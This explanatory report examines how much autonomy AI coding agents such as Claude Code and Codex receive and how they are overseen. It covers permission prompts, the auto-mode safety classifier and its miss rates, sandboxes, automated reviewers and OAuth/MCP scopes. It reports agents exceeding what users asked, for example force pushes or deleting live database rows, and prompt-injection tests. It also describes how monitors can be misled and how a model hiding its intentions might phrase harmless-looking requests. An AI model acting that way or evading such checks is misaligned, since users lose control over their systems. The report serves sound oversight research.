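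The classifier blocks some harmless actions and lets some dangerous ones through. In Anthropic's tests before the launch, the first stage alone blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from its employees' work. Adding the second stage cut this to 0.4 per cent but let more dangerous actions through. Anthropic had collected 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. The first stage alone missed 6.6 per cent of them, and the full system missed 17 per cent, or about nine. With so few cases, the full system's true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 per cent.

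In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it could treat "Clean up the PR" as consent to a force push. The programmer's request could be misread in the same way, so a block is likely but not certain.

### What 1,053 testers caught

The main evidence for the new default comes from a study in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers who believed they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved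 it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier.

The testers rejected only 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent, while the classifier blocked 937, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and that testers rejected only 6 that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
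| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both a person and the classifier, they would have stopped $137 + 800 + 6 = 943$, or about 89.6 per cent. That is 76 percentage points more than a person alone and about half a point more than the classifier alone, but it would require prompting a person for every command.

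If people had caught the same share of the classifier's misses as they did of all the commands, they would have rejected about 16 of the 116, rather than six. The commands the classifier missed may therefore also have been harder for people to catch. If so, a human reviewer would be a poor backup when the classifier fails.

Early in a session, testers rejected about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands, but after 50 or more prompts this fell to about 5 per cent. The classifier's rate stayed flat. The fall supports the usual explanation for careless approvals, which is approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes with repeated requests. But fatigue can't explain most of the failures, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. Asking less often would therefore leave most of the problem unsolved.

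The design leaves some doubt about how far the result applies to ordinary work. The testers had no code of their own at risk, and a developer with a week of unsaved changes might read a delete command more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated have a reason to pay more attention than usual. It is unclear which effect is larger.

The substitution may also have favoured the classifier. A command swapped in from outside probably had little to do with the tester's task, which would make it easier to catch because the classifier compares actions with what the user asked for. Real overreach usually grows out of the task, as the force push does, and on Anthropic's 52 real cases the catch rate was 83 per cent rather than 89. The study also included no harmless commands for the classifier to judge, so software that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent. The separate test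 on employees' work provides the evidence that the classifier doesn't block everything.

Finally, Anthropic commissioned the study, sells the product and wanted to change the default, which is a good reason for someone else to repeat the study. But the gap of 75 percentage points is so large that there would still be a gap even if bias had inflated it considerably.

### Why people click yes

Outside the study, users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Like the loan officer's low rate of reversals, this proves little by itself, since nearly all the commands may be harmless. Anthropic gives more weight to a comparison between single actions and the plans Claude presents before starting work. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans, thirteen times the rate for single actions.

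The comparison shows that people don't approve everything by reflex. But a programmer may reject a safe plan because she would rather fix the tax calculation in a different file, so the 39 per cent doesn't measure how often people caught something dangerous. Plans are still easier to review than commands, because they are written in ordinary language and arrive once per task instead of once per command.

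A command's text, by contrast, may not reveal what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents use file systems, found that user review played a part in 105 of 290 reported problems. In 80 of them, the user had switched to approving everything automatically. In 31, the prompt hadn't given the user enough information. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains, and the prompt doesn't show that code.

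*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), an independent survey of 203 developers, suggests that careless approval of prompts is not limited to people who are careless in general. The survey asked about seven types of action, such as reading secret files, changing production settings and running destructive commands. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type without a close look. Among the others it was 67 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

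Among developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70 per cent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which may affect both how many incidents they hear of and how readily they approve actions. Developers who checked diffs, the line-by-line record of what has changed, were more careful about four of the seven types. The survey relied on self-reports and can't establish causation. Still, respondents had nothing to gain from describing themselves as inattentive, and unlike Anthropic's testers, they work on real projects.

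### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, where 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. It also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The agent did harm at level 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

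These figures are shares only of the sessions flagged as suspicious, and Anthropic doesn't report how often each mode led to a flag. Suppose, for illustration, that the safety systems flagged 10 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 30 of every 1,000 in auto mode. Serious harm would then occur in about 0.63 of every 1,000 manual sessions and about 0.72 of every 1,000 in auto mode, which would reverse the ranking.

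Users had also chosen their own mode. Someone about to change a live database may well have preferred to approve each step, and manual sessions would then contain more serious harm because the work was more dangerous. The testers' study avoids this problem because both reviewers saw every command. But it included no real harm, so the two sources partly fill each other's gaps.

### Tests by outsiders

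Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, tested the classifier on deliberately hostile material. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, partly in response to Apollo's findings, its miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. The tests included cases that Anthropic never saw, so it is unlikely that the company only patched the examples it knew about.

At Anthropic's request, another company, Trajectory Labs, ran 720 prompt injection attempts against each of several models. None succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode, while 42 (5.83 per cent) succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, working in the coding agent Codex with an automated reviewer. Anthropic adds that OpenAI has since updated its reviewer. With all permission checks off, an average of 0.09 per cent of attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models, or less than one in 720, so nearly all the resistance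 came from the models and there were almost no successful attacks left for auto mode to stop.

In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection to automated approval. The software, like the people it replaces, judges the text of a command without observing its effects. Their example is `make clean && make`, which normally deletes temporary files and rebuilds a program. What it deletes depends on a file in the project. In one project it deletes a folder of temporary files, and in another it deletes the source code and its whole history. A reviewer who sees only the command can't tell which will happen.

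Anthropic instructs its classifier to judge an action's real effect. If Claude has just written a script, the classifier can read it among the earlier actions. But it can't read a script that already existed, because Anthropic withholds the results of Claude's file reads to protect the classifier from manipulation.

Their alternative, Caper, first runs each command in a sandboxed copy of the project with no network connection. A model then reads a short report of what changed and either keeps the result or restores the earlier state. Harm occurred in 6.7 per cent of cases on one set of test tasks and 7.8 per cent on a second. With six existing systems, including auto mode, the rates ranged from 14.8 to 21.2 per cent on the first set and from 35.3 to 94.1 per cent on the second. The second set suits Caper particularly well because the text of each command conceals the harm. The results are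 good evidence about judging commands by their text, but they are poor evidence about the product Anthropic sells because the researchers ran auto mode with another company's model as the classifier and with an agent that wasn't Claude.

### Boundary first, reviewer second

Codex divides the work differently. OpenAI separates the sandbox mode, which determines what Codex can technically do, from the approval policy, which determines when it must ask. These correspond to authority and autonomy, respectively. In the usual setting, Codex can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands, all without asking. It must request approval to go beyond that, for instance to access the network.

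In April 2026, OpenAI introduced its own automated reviewer for those requests. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) illustrate it in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* with 10,000 actions from the company's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person in manual mode. The reviewer approved 713 and refused 7. After four of the refusals Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked a person.

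Codex's reviewer isn't obviously better than Anthropic's classifier. It refused 90.3 per cent of a set of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped its task, and Trębacz and colleagues found that it could be misled into approving commands. The important difference is how much damage a mistake can do. While Codex stays in the sandbox, the operating system stops it from writing outside the chosen folder, regardless of any model's output. When Claude Code runs in auto mode without a sandbox, a bad command that passes the classifier has the same access to the machine as the programmer.

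The sandbox has a drawback too, because nothing reviews what happens inside it. Codex could ruin the tax code in the chosen folder without the reviewer seeing a request. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that a model hiding its intentions could do damage there, or write a request that looks innocent.

Claude Code also has a sandbox, which users can combine with auto mode. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84 per cent, because a command that can't reach anything valuable doesn't need a person's approval. Sandboxing can therefore reduce fatigue without relying on a model to judge danger. But sandboxes take work to configure, and many coding tasks still need access outside them. In its own setup, described in *Running Codex safely*, OpenAI sends approvals to the automated reviewer and also requires Codex to stay in a sandbox.

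### More autonomous, better controlled, or both?

Auto mode makes the agent more autonomous by Feng and colleagues' definition, because the user takes part in fewer decisions. It also reduces the user's involvement in a way unrelated to the classifier, by encouraging Claude to keep working without stopping to ask what the user meant. For example, Claude might not ask the programmer whether the refund should include shipping, and no safety check replaces that question.

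The agent has the same command line, files and credentials as before, so its authority hardly changes. The number of dangerous actions within its reach that are stopped does change, and how it changes depends on what the user did before.

For someone who behaves like the testers, switching to auto mode means giving up control but probably also lowers risk. The testers let 910 dangerous commands through and the classifier let 116 through, so an agent in auto mode would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands before more of them ran. Longer unattended sessions will increase the number of attempts, but probably not eightfold. This is evidence against the general claim that giving up control raises risk, at least where the control consisted of clicking yes.

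A user who switches Claude Code from bypass mode to auto mode gets a less autonomous, better controlled agent, because a classifier now blocks some of its commands and sometimes makes it check with her. For a programmer who reads and understands every command, auto mode may be a step backwards, and Anthropic itself calls the change "arguably a regression" for careful reviewers. Judging by Anthropic's 52 real cases of overreach, such a programmer would have to catch more than about 83 per cent of them to do better than the classifier. Some people can surely do that, but only for an hour or so.

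The default applies to all of these users. Vonk (2026) had chosen to switch to auto mode in June and knew what it did, but in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* he objects that a default "also applies to everyone who never thought about it". Anthropic could reply that manual approval was a default too, and that people who never thought about it were approving 97 per cent of the prompts. That is fair, but the careful minority still lose manual approval unless they notice the change and press two keys to go back.

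A programmer who approves a command makes the decision herself, even if hastily. In auto mode, the decision follows a list of rules that Anthropic wrote. She can edit the list, but most people leave defaults alone. Auto mode has probably made it easier to stop harm for most users, but it leaves them fewer decisions. By the reasoning of the think tank interface, some of the responsibility for a bad command should then move from the programmer to Anthropic.

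Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves, rather than rely on the classifier, for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. This seems at odds with a study in which people missed 86 per cent of dangerous commands. The advice makes more sense if the reviewer is an engineer who knows the system and has one important request to review that day instead of more than fifty. The study didn't test that situation. Its testers caught only 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in their sessions, which is not encouraging, but they were looking at somebody else's project.

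She can arrange this without giving up auto mode. If she adds an ask rule for the command that deploys the shop's software, Claude Code will prompt her every time, even if the classifier would have allowed the command. But the rule matches the command as written, so a script that does the same thing under another name may not trigger it. If the agent does not need access to the live database, she can keep the database password off the machine where the agent runs.

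## How much independence people and products give agents in practice

A product's settings determine how far an agent can run alone, and users choose among those settings. Most of the large-scale evidence comes from the companies that make and run the agents, because they hold the logs of those choices. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) covers millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026, before auto mode existed.

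Anthropic used data from two sources, Claude Code and its public API. In Claude Code, it can follow a session from start to finish, so it knows how long Claude worked and whether the user stepped in. But Claude Code is one product that people use overwhelmingly for software. The API, through which other companies build Claude into their own agents, covers thousands of customers and many kinds of work, but Anthropic has no reliable way to link the separate tool calls into sessions. So Anthropic can use API data to estimate how many actions across many industries are risky, but not how long a customer's agent runs by itself.

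### How long Claude works alone

Anthropic measured how long Claude Code's turns last. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months, but the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled by mid-February and many people came back from holiday projects to narrower tasks at work.

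The rise was smooth, with no jump when a new model came out. Anthropic concludes that models could handle more autonomy than people give them, and calls the difference a "deployment overhang". Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic also cites a METR estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. It notes that this figure measures how hard a task is for a person, not how long the model runs. Programmers also have good reason to supervise work that fails half the time, so part of the overhang may be sensible caution.

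Turn length doesn't show how many agents a person runs at once. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) added up how long each user's agents ran in OpenAI's Codex. On 11 June 2026, the total was 2.5 hours for the median OpenAI employee who used Codex and about 71 hours at the 99th percentile, equivalent to more than four agents running throughout a sixteen-hour waking day. Someone with four agents running can interrupt any of them but can't read everything they do. OpenAI's staff aren't typical users, because they have no usage limits and know the models unusually well. Outside the company, about two-thirds of Codex users never had two agents running at once in the week before 11 June.

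### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent among people with around ten sessions.

Auto-approval and interruptions can both rise with experience because users change how they supervise. When the programmer with the tax bug is new to Claude Code, she reviews each action before it runs. If Claude wants to edit the wrong file, she says no at the prompt and doesn't need to interrupt. A few hundred sessions later, she has turned the prompts off and watches the work as it happens. If Claude starts to edit the wrong file now, she has to stop it in the middle of a turn, which counts as an interruption.

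Anthropic takes the pattern as a sign of active monitoring, and argues that requiring approval for every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It also gives other possible explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction, and some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people changing Claude Code's default setting, which was to ask for approval. The comparison is also limited to people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone among them who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out had averaged about five a day, and such heavy users may have supervised differently from the start.

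Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for 500,000 interruptions and for Claude's own stops in 500,000 completed turns. The most common were:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or supply technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To collect test results or other clues to a problem | 21% | Claude was too slow, had hung or was doing too much | 17% |
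| To find out what an unclear request meant | 13% | They had enough help to carry on alone | 7% |
| To ask for a password or other access it lacked | 12% | They preferred to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Preventing a dangerous action is not among the common reasons for interrupting Claude, although some corrections may have prevented harm. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 per cent of developers said they intervene because the agent has misunderstood the task, and 34 per cent because it is about to run a risky or destructive command. A rising interruption rate is therefore better evidence that people are steering the agent than that they are protecting themselves from it. People can take a few seconds to correct a misunderstanding, but a command that deletes a folder may finish before they react.

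Wu and colleagues also found no sign that developers who give agents more autonomy compensate by taking more care elsewhere. These developers more often approved the requests that still needed approval without a close look, and they were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access. The survey didn't measure interruptions, so they may still have been watching the screen. Of all respondents, 57 per cent said they watch the agent's output and step in when needed.

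Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* reports that Perplexity's Computer agent also paused for its user in 38 per cent of sessions, and that 24.2 per cent of sessions included an approval prompt. Most of Claude's stops are what Safin and Balta call escalations, which depend on the model recognising that it needs help. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Claude may also stop less often now than in the Claude sessions described above, because auto mode encourages it to keep going.

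### A million tool calls, scored by a model

For the API data, Claude rated 998,481 tool calls from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 meant a mistake would have no consequences, and a 10 meant it could cause substantial harm. Low autonomy meant the agent seemed to be following explicit instructions, and high autonomy meant it seemed to be operating independently. Anthropic did not set criteria for individual scores and relied on Claude's judgement, so the scores are useful mainly for comparing actions. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores.

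Routine checks on whether a system was working scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Showing patients' medical records to a user who asked for them scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Few groups scored high on both. One of them, hiding code in ordinary software features to steal access keys, scored 8.0 for autonomy and 6.0 for risk, but Anthropic suspects that many such cases were security tests. Anthropic also couldn't tell whether the cryptocurrency trades in the data, which scored only 2.2 for risk, involved real money.

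About 80 per cent of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 per cent, and only 0.8 per cent of the actions seemed irreversible.

The first two figures are probably too high. When Anthropic checked by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it judged that no person was involved, but it sometimes judged that a person was involved when none was, for instance because the agent was moderating a message written by a person. On the other hand, a customer may have staff who review the agent's work later, which Anthropic can't see. Human involvement fell as tasks got harder, from 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks to 67 per cent on complex ones.

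The 0.8 per cent is a share of actions, and the share of tasks that include an irreversible action could be much larger. If an agent spends 99 steps reading, drafting and checking before it emails a customer, only 1 per cent of its actions are irreversible, but every such task includes one. The sample also gives extra weight to jobs that take many steps, such as repeated edits to code. Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls, and code is easier to test and undo than a payment or a medical decision.

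### What users had already allowed

By June 2026, many people had changed Claude Code's default permission settings. Anthropic found that 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written at least one allow rule for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

Many of these rules let the agent do almost anything. Anthropic reports that 5 per cent allow any shell command, and "another 43%" allow any program in a language such as Python, which in practice is about the same. The wording doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all active users, which seems the more natural reading, nearly everyone who wrote a rule had approved arbitrary code in advance, compared with just under half if they are shares of rule-writers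 only.

A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, and 62 per cent of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. These choices raise the agent's autonomy without changing its authority.

People may write broad rules partly because they can't predict what the agent will do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which combined interviews with a survey of 115 software practitioners, found that practitioners understand an agent mostly through what they can see, such as its output and its changes. It also found that they decide on permissions by rules of thumb, such as how risky or familiar the task is, without fully assessing what the agent is about to do. This works reasonably well for a single request but badly for a standing rule, because a rule written during a familiar task still applies during an unfamiliar one.

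Auto mode, which suspends the broadest allow rules, has since changed what happens in many of these sessions. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps for individual and team subscribers. Future figures on automatic approval will therefore reflect Anthropic's choice of default as well as how much users trust the agent.

### Who decides what

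A person who approves no commands may still decide everything important about the task. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to identify the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and credit each one to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, but only about 20 per cent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. For example, a programmer might decide that customers should get back the extra tax they paid and leave Claude to decide how to write the refund code.

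Claude took about ten actions per instruction on average, and sometimes more than 100. It took about eight when the user made most of the execution decisions and about 16 when Claude made most of the planning decisions. It took about five per instruction from users who seemed to be novices in the subject and 12 from those who seemed to be experts. After adjusting for the type and value of the work, the user's occupation, the month and the model, Anthropic found that the number of actions rose by 9 per cent with each step on a five-point scale of expertise. Over the four steps from bottom to top, that compounds to 41 per cent more actions ($1.09^4 \approx 1.41$), so much of the raw gap probably reflects the kinds of work that experts bring.

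Experts also succeeded more often. Novices' sessions ended in success backed by hard evidence, such as passing tests, 15 per cent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for users rated intermediate or higher. This suggests that long chains of unsupervised work can accompany good direction as well as neglect. The figures exclude sessions that run without a user present, which make up a substantial share of Claude Code's use and in which people presumably make fewer decisions along the way.

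The 70 per cent may also overstate how much people decide. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* describes plan approval as a way to move the user's attention from single steps to the overall strategy, where users most want to exercise judgement. But in a randomised trial in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with Claude Code, and 86 per cent of the time they chose the option that the agent had been randomly assigned to favour. If each option had an equal chance of being the favoured one, analysts who ignored the agent would have matched it at most half the time.

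A log of such a session could record a decision as the analyst's when the agent had largely made it. The same doubt applies when Claude stops to offer a choice between approaches, which is its most common reason for stopping. Following the agent's advice does no harm when several answers are reasonable, as they often are in this kind of work, but it is a problem if the person is there to catch bad advice.

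### Thirty products seen from outside

Anthropic and OpenAI can describe only their own users. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* compares 30 widely used products from many companies, using the five user roles proposed by Feng and colleagues. Its nine researchers, who include Feng, relied on public documents, correspondence with developers and, where possible, demonstrations, but did not test how the agents behave.

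| Type of product | Number | Usual autonomy level | How a person takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat apps with tools | 12 | 1–3 | The agent usually acts, then waits for the next message |
| Browser agents | 5 | 4–5 | The user has few chances to steer once the task starts |
| Business workflow agents | 13 | 1–2 during design, 3–5 in use | Staff set up the agent, then an event such as a new email can start it |

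The researchers found that companies publish far less about safety than about features. They looked for eight kinds of safety information on each of the 30 products and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 items. They found no results from the company's own safety tests for 25 products, and no sign of outside testing for 23. Thirteen products had what AI Agent Index's *Further Details* calls "frontier levels of autonomy", but only four of those had any published safety evaluation of the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Companies may have done tests they didn't publish, but customers can't use those to choose a product.

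Twenty products had a documented way to pause or stop the agent. Four that run autonomously had none: Alibaba's Mobile-Agent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. An off switch is the only control that Feng and colleagues require even at level 5. On some business platforms, a manager can only stop all of the company's agents at once, so the owner of the small firm might have to shut down the agent answering her customers to stop a malfunctioning invoice agent.

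The ratings describe products as they stood on 31 December 2025, and the researchers do not appear to have published a newer edition. Companies had four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

### Where the label and the use diverge

A single product can cover most of the scale. The AI Agent Index rates Claude Code at levels 1 to 4 and describes it as most like a simple chatbot in plan mode. But Claude drafts the plan in that mode, whereas a level 1 user does the planning herself. In bypass mode, the user approves almost nothing, which looks closer to level 5 than to level 4, although Claude can still ask questions and the user can redirect it. In June, a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, when the product still asked for approval by default.

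The rating of Perplexity's browser, Comet, may make it look more independent than it has to be. AI Agent Index's *Comet* gives it level 4 or 5. The raters couldn't decide which because they had never seen it ask for approval, and they marked its approval requirements as "not applicable". But according to ICAI's *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant*, Comet now asks users whether they want to browse by themselves, let the assistant do it once, or let it act automatically. The raters may have tried an earlier version. Because users can now choose, the same browser could be used at either end of the scale.

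Businesses use HubSpot's Breeze to build agents for sales and customer service. By default, new agents need approval for their actions. However, agents that start automatically, for example when a customer's record changes, can run in the background without approval, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* puts those at level 5. Breeze works mainly inside a company's own databases and tools, which is the main limit on the damage its agents can do.

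Differences between users may matter more than differences between tasks. Wu and colleagues asked developers how much autonomy they give agents in 11 activities, from planning to testing. Differences between developers explained 27.6 per cent of the variation in answers, while differences between activities explained only 2.1 per cent. Most of the rest remained unexplained. The researchers first used the five user roles to ask about autonomy, but switched to a plain scale from close supervision to independent work because people in the pilot study found the roles hard to interpret. Only 20 per cent of the developers said they log or audit what their agents do, which means many of their employers would struggle to find out how much independence the agents have.

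## Giving an agent access to mail, files and other services

Settings determine when an agent stops to ask for approval, and a sandbox limits what it can change on one computer. But the owner's mailbox, documents and bank account are on other companies' servers, where an agent can do only what its credentials allow. If she gave it her passwords, it could do everything she can until she changed them. Most large online services offer OAuth, a standard that lets her give a program part of her access without revealing her password.

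### From a request to an access token

Suppose the owner keeps her mail in Gmail and wants a new agent to find, file and pay the electrician's invoice. To read her mail, the agent's software goes through these steps:

1. It opens a Google page in her browser and requests one or more scopes. Finding the invoice means reading messages and attachments, so it requests `gmail.readonly`.
2. She signs in to Google, which shows a consent screen with the agent's name and the access it wants.
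3. If she agrees, Google sends her browser back to the agent's software with an authorization code, which can't open the mailbox by itself.
4. The software exchanges the code for an access token. Under OAuth 2.1, the latest draft of the standard, it must also present a secret that it generated at the start, so a thief who intercepts only the code can't use it.
5. The harness attaches the token to each request it sends to Gmail. Gmail checks that the token is valid and covers the operation, then returns the messages. If the model tries to send an email, Gmail refuses.
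6. The token expires, often within an hour. The software may also have a refresh token, which gets it new access tokens without asking her again, until she or Google revokes the access.

Ibrahim and Li (2026) explain in *Overlaying Governance* that a token records what the user consented to and for how long, while the service still decides whether to allow each request. The token's contents don't change after the service issues it, so if an agent with a one-hour token finds the invoice it needs in two minutes, the token still opens the mailbox for the rest of the hour.

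### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024, saves developers from writing a separate connection between every agent and every service. The service or another party runs an MCP server that offers tools such as "search mail", and an MCP client in the agent's software calls them. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that the protocol's development kits are downloaded more than 400 million times a month. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories.

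The current rules, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), date from 28 July and build on OAuth 2.1. When a client calls a protected server without a token, the server returns an error that directs the client to the authorization server, which issues tokens. The error should also list the scopes the client needs. The client then opens the owner's browser, and the consent screen, code and token follow as before. The client must specify which MCP server the token is for, and that server must reject tokens issued for any other, so a token stolen from the mail server won't work at the accounts server.

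Suppose the mail server also stores files, and the agent tries to save the invoice with a token that only covers reading. The server returns another error listing the missing scope, and the client can then ask the owner for more access, which is called step-up authorization. She gets the request when the agent needs the access, so she can tell what it is for. But the client is supposed to request the new scopes together with all the earlier ones, so its access grows as the task goes on. The procedure doesn't remove the agent's access to her mail once it has found the invoice.

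Different parties enforce the different limits:

| Limit | Who sets it | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Scopes the agent requests | The client, guided by the MCP server | Nobody has to; asking for as little as possible is only a recommendation |
| Scopes the agent receives | The owner, on the consent screen | The authorization server |
| Where the token works | The client, when it requests the token | The MCP server |
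| What the token allows, and until when | The authorization server | The MCP server |
| When the agent asks before acting | The owner or the agent's developer | The agent's own software |

Authorization is optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and a server running on the owner's own computer normally takes its credentials from that computer's settings instead of using MCP's authorization procedure. If a server doesn't specify which scopes to request, the client requests all the scopes the server lists. MCP's *Security Best Practices* warns developers against listing every possible scope, because a thief who steals a broad token can use every permission it grants.

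The owner may also have granted more access than her agent's token covers. Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that a typical MCP setup involves more than a user and an application. If another company runs the mail server, that server needs its own token for Gmail, because MCP forbids it from passing on the one it received from the client. The agent's token for the mail server could therefore be narrow while the server's own token covers her whole mailbox.

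### When ChatGPT asks, and what it can reach

ChatGPT connects to Gmail, Google Drive, Slack and other services through what OpenAI calls apps. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists the settings a user may see: "Always ask", "Allow read actions", "Allow low-risk actions" and, for some apps, "Allow all actions". The default is "Allow low-risk actions".

OpenAI's app permissions settings control when ChatGPT asks for approval. OpenAI's *Connected apps on ChatGPT* explains that they "do not grant an app new access". What ChatGPT can reach depends on the app's functions, the access the user granted when she connected it and any company controls. If she switches from "Allow all actions" to "Always ask", she lowers the agent's autonomy but leaves its authority unchanged. To remove its access to her mail, she has to disconnect the account.

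A user who connects Google apps to ChatGPT must approve every permission it requests for them, according to OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT*. She can choose not to connect Google Drive, but if the Gmail app requests permission to send mail, she can't connect it just for reading.

The approval setting matters most when nobody is supervising the agent. Some users can create a task that starts whenever a matching Gmail message arrives, so a stranger may be able to start the agent by sending an email. The task pauses if an action needs approval, but under the low-risk setting some actions go ahead without approval.

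Disconnecting Gmail stops future access, but it doesn't automatically delete conversations, saved files or memories that contain information from the user's mail. The Gmail scope controls only what leaves the mailbox, and ChatGPT can use information from connected apps in its web searches.

### Limits that scopes can't express

Google lists the scopes an application can request for Gmail. The main ones are:

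| Scope | What it allows | Google's classification |
|---|---|---|
| `gmail.metadata` | Viewing labels and headers, but not the text of messages | Restricted |
| `gmail.readonly` | Viewing messages and settings | Restricted |
| `gmail.send` | Sending mail | Sensitive |
| `gmail.compose` | Managing drafts and sending mail | Restricted |
| `gmail.modify` | Reading, composing and sending, but not immediate permanent deletion | Restricted |
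| `mail.google.com` | Everything, including permanent deletion | Restricted |

"Restricted" is the strictest class, so Google treats reading a mailbox as more sensitive than sending from it. That makes sense for a mailbox full of contracts and password resets. But no scope on Google's list covers a single message, sender or folder, so the agent needs access to every message to read the one with the electrician's invoice.

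The owner might also want the agent to draft a reply for her to send. Gmail won't enforce this limit, because the scope for managing drafts also allows sending. Her agent's software would have to prevent sending, for example by not giving the agent a tool for it.

Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond OAuth* that OAuth scopes specify types of operation, such as "transfer", but not the details, such as "100 dollars to Bob". A bank that wants to let an agent make that payment can therefore only give it permission to make any transfer. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) adds that a fixed scope doesn't limit how many times an agent may do something, so an agent allowed to pay an electrician once could pay him twice.

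Services could offer finer scopes, such as transfers of up to 500 dollars, but there would quickly be too many combinations of amount, recipient and date to manage. Some details also aren't known in advance, as in Sharma and colleagues' example of a user who wants to pay a quarter of her Citi balance from her Chase account. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets a request include exact details, but she would then have to approve each payment separately.

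Even choosing among existing scopes can be difficult. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines the scopes for 517 Google programming interfaces, where several scopes may allow the same operation. Google leaves the choice to developers, who may prefer one broad scope that also covers features they might add later.

Narrower permissions help where services offer them. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes an attack on a coding agent that a read-only token for one repository would have prevented. But the user's next task was to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and the one after that might need a different repository. A user who has to reconnect the agent for every task will probably give it broad access eventually.

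### Least privilege at five levels

Surapani and colleagues apply least privilege at five levels, and OAuth scopes mainly help with the first. For the invoice, it might look like this:

| Level | What to limit | For the electrician's invoice |
|---|---|---|
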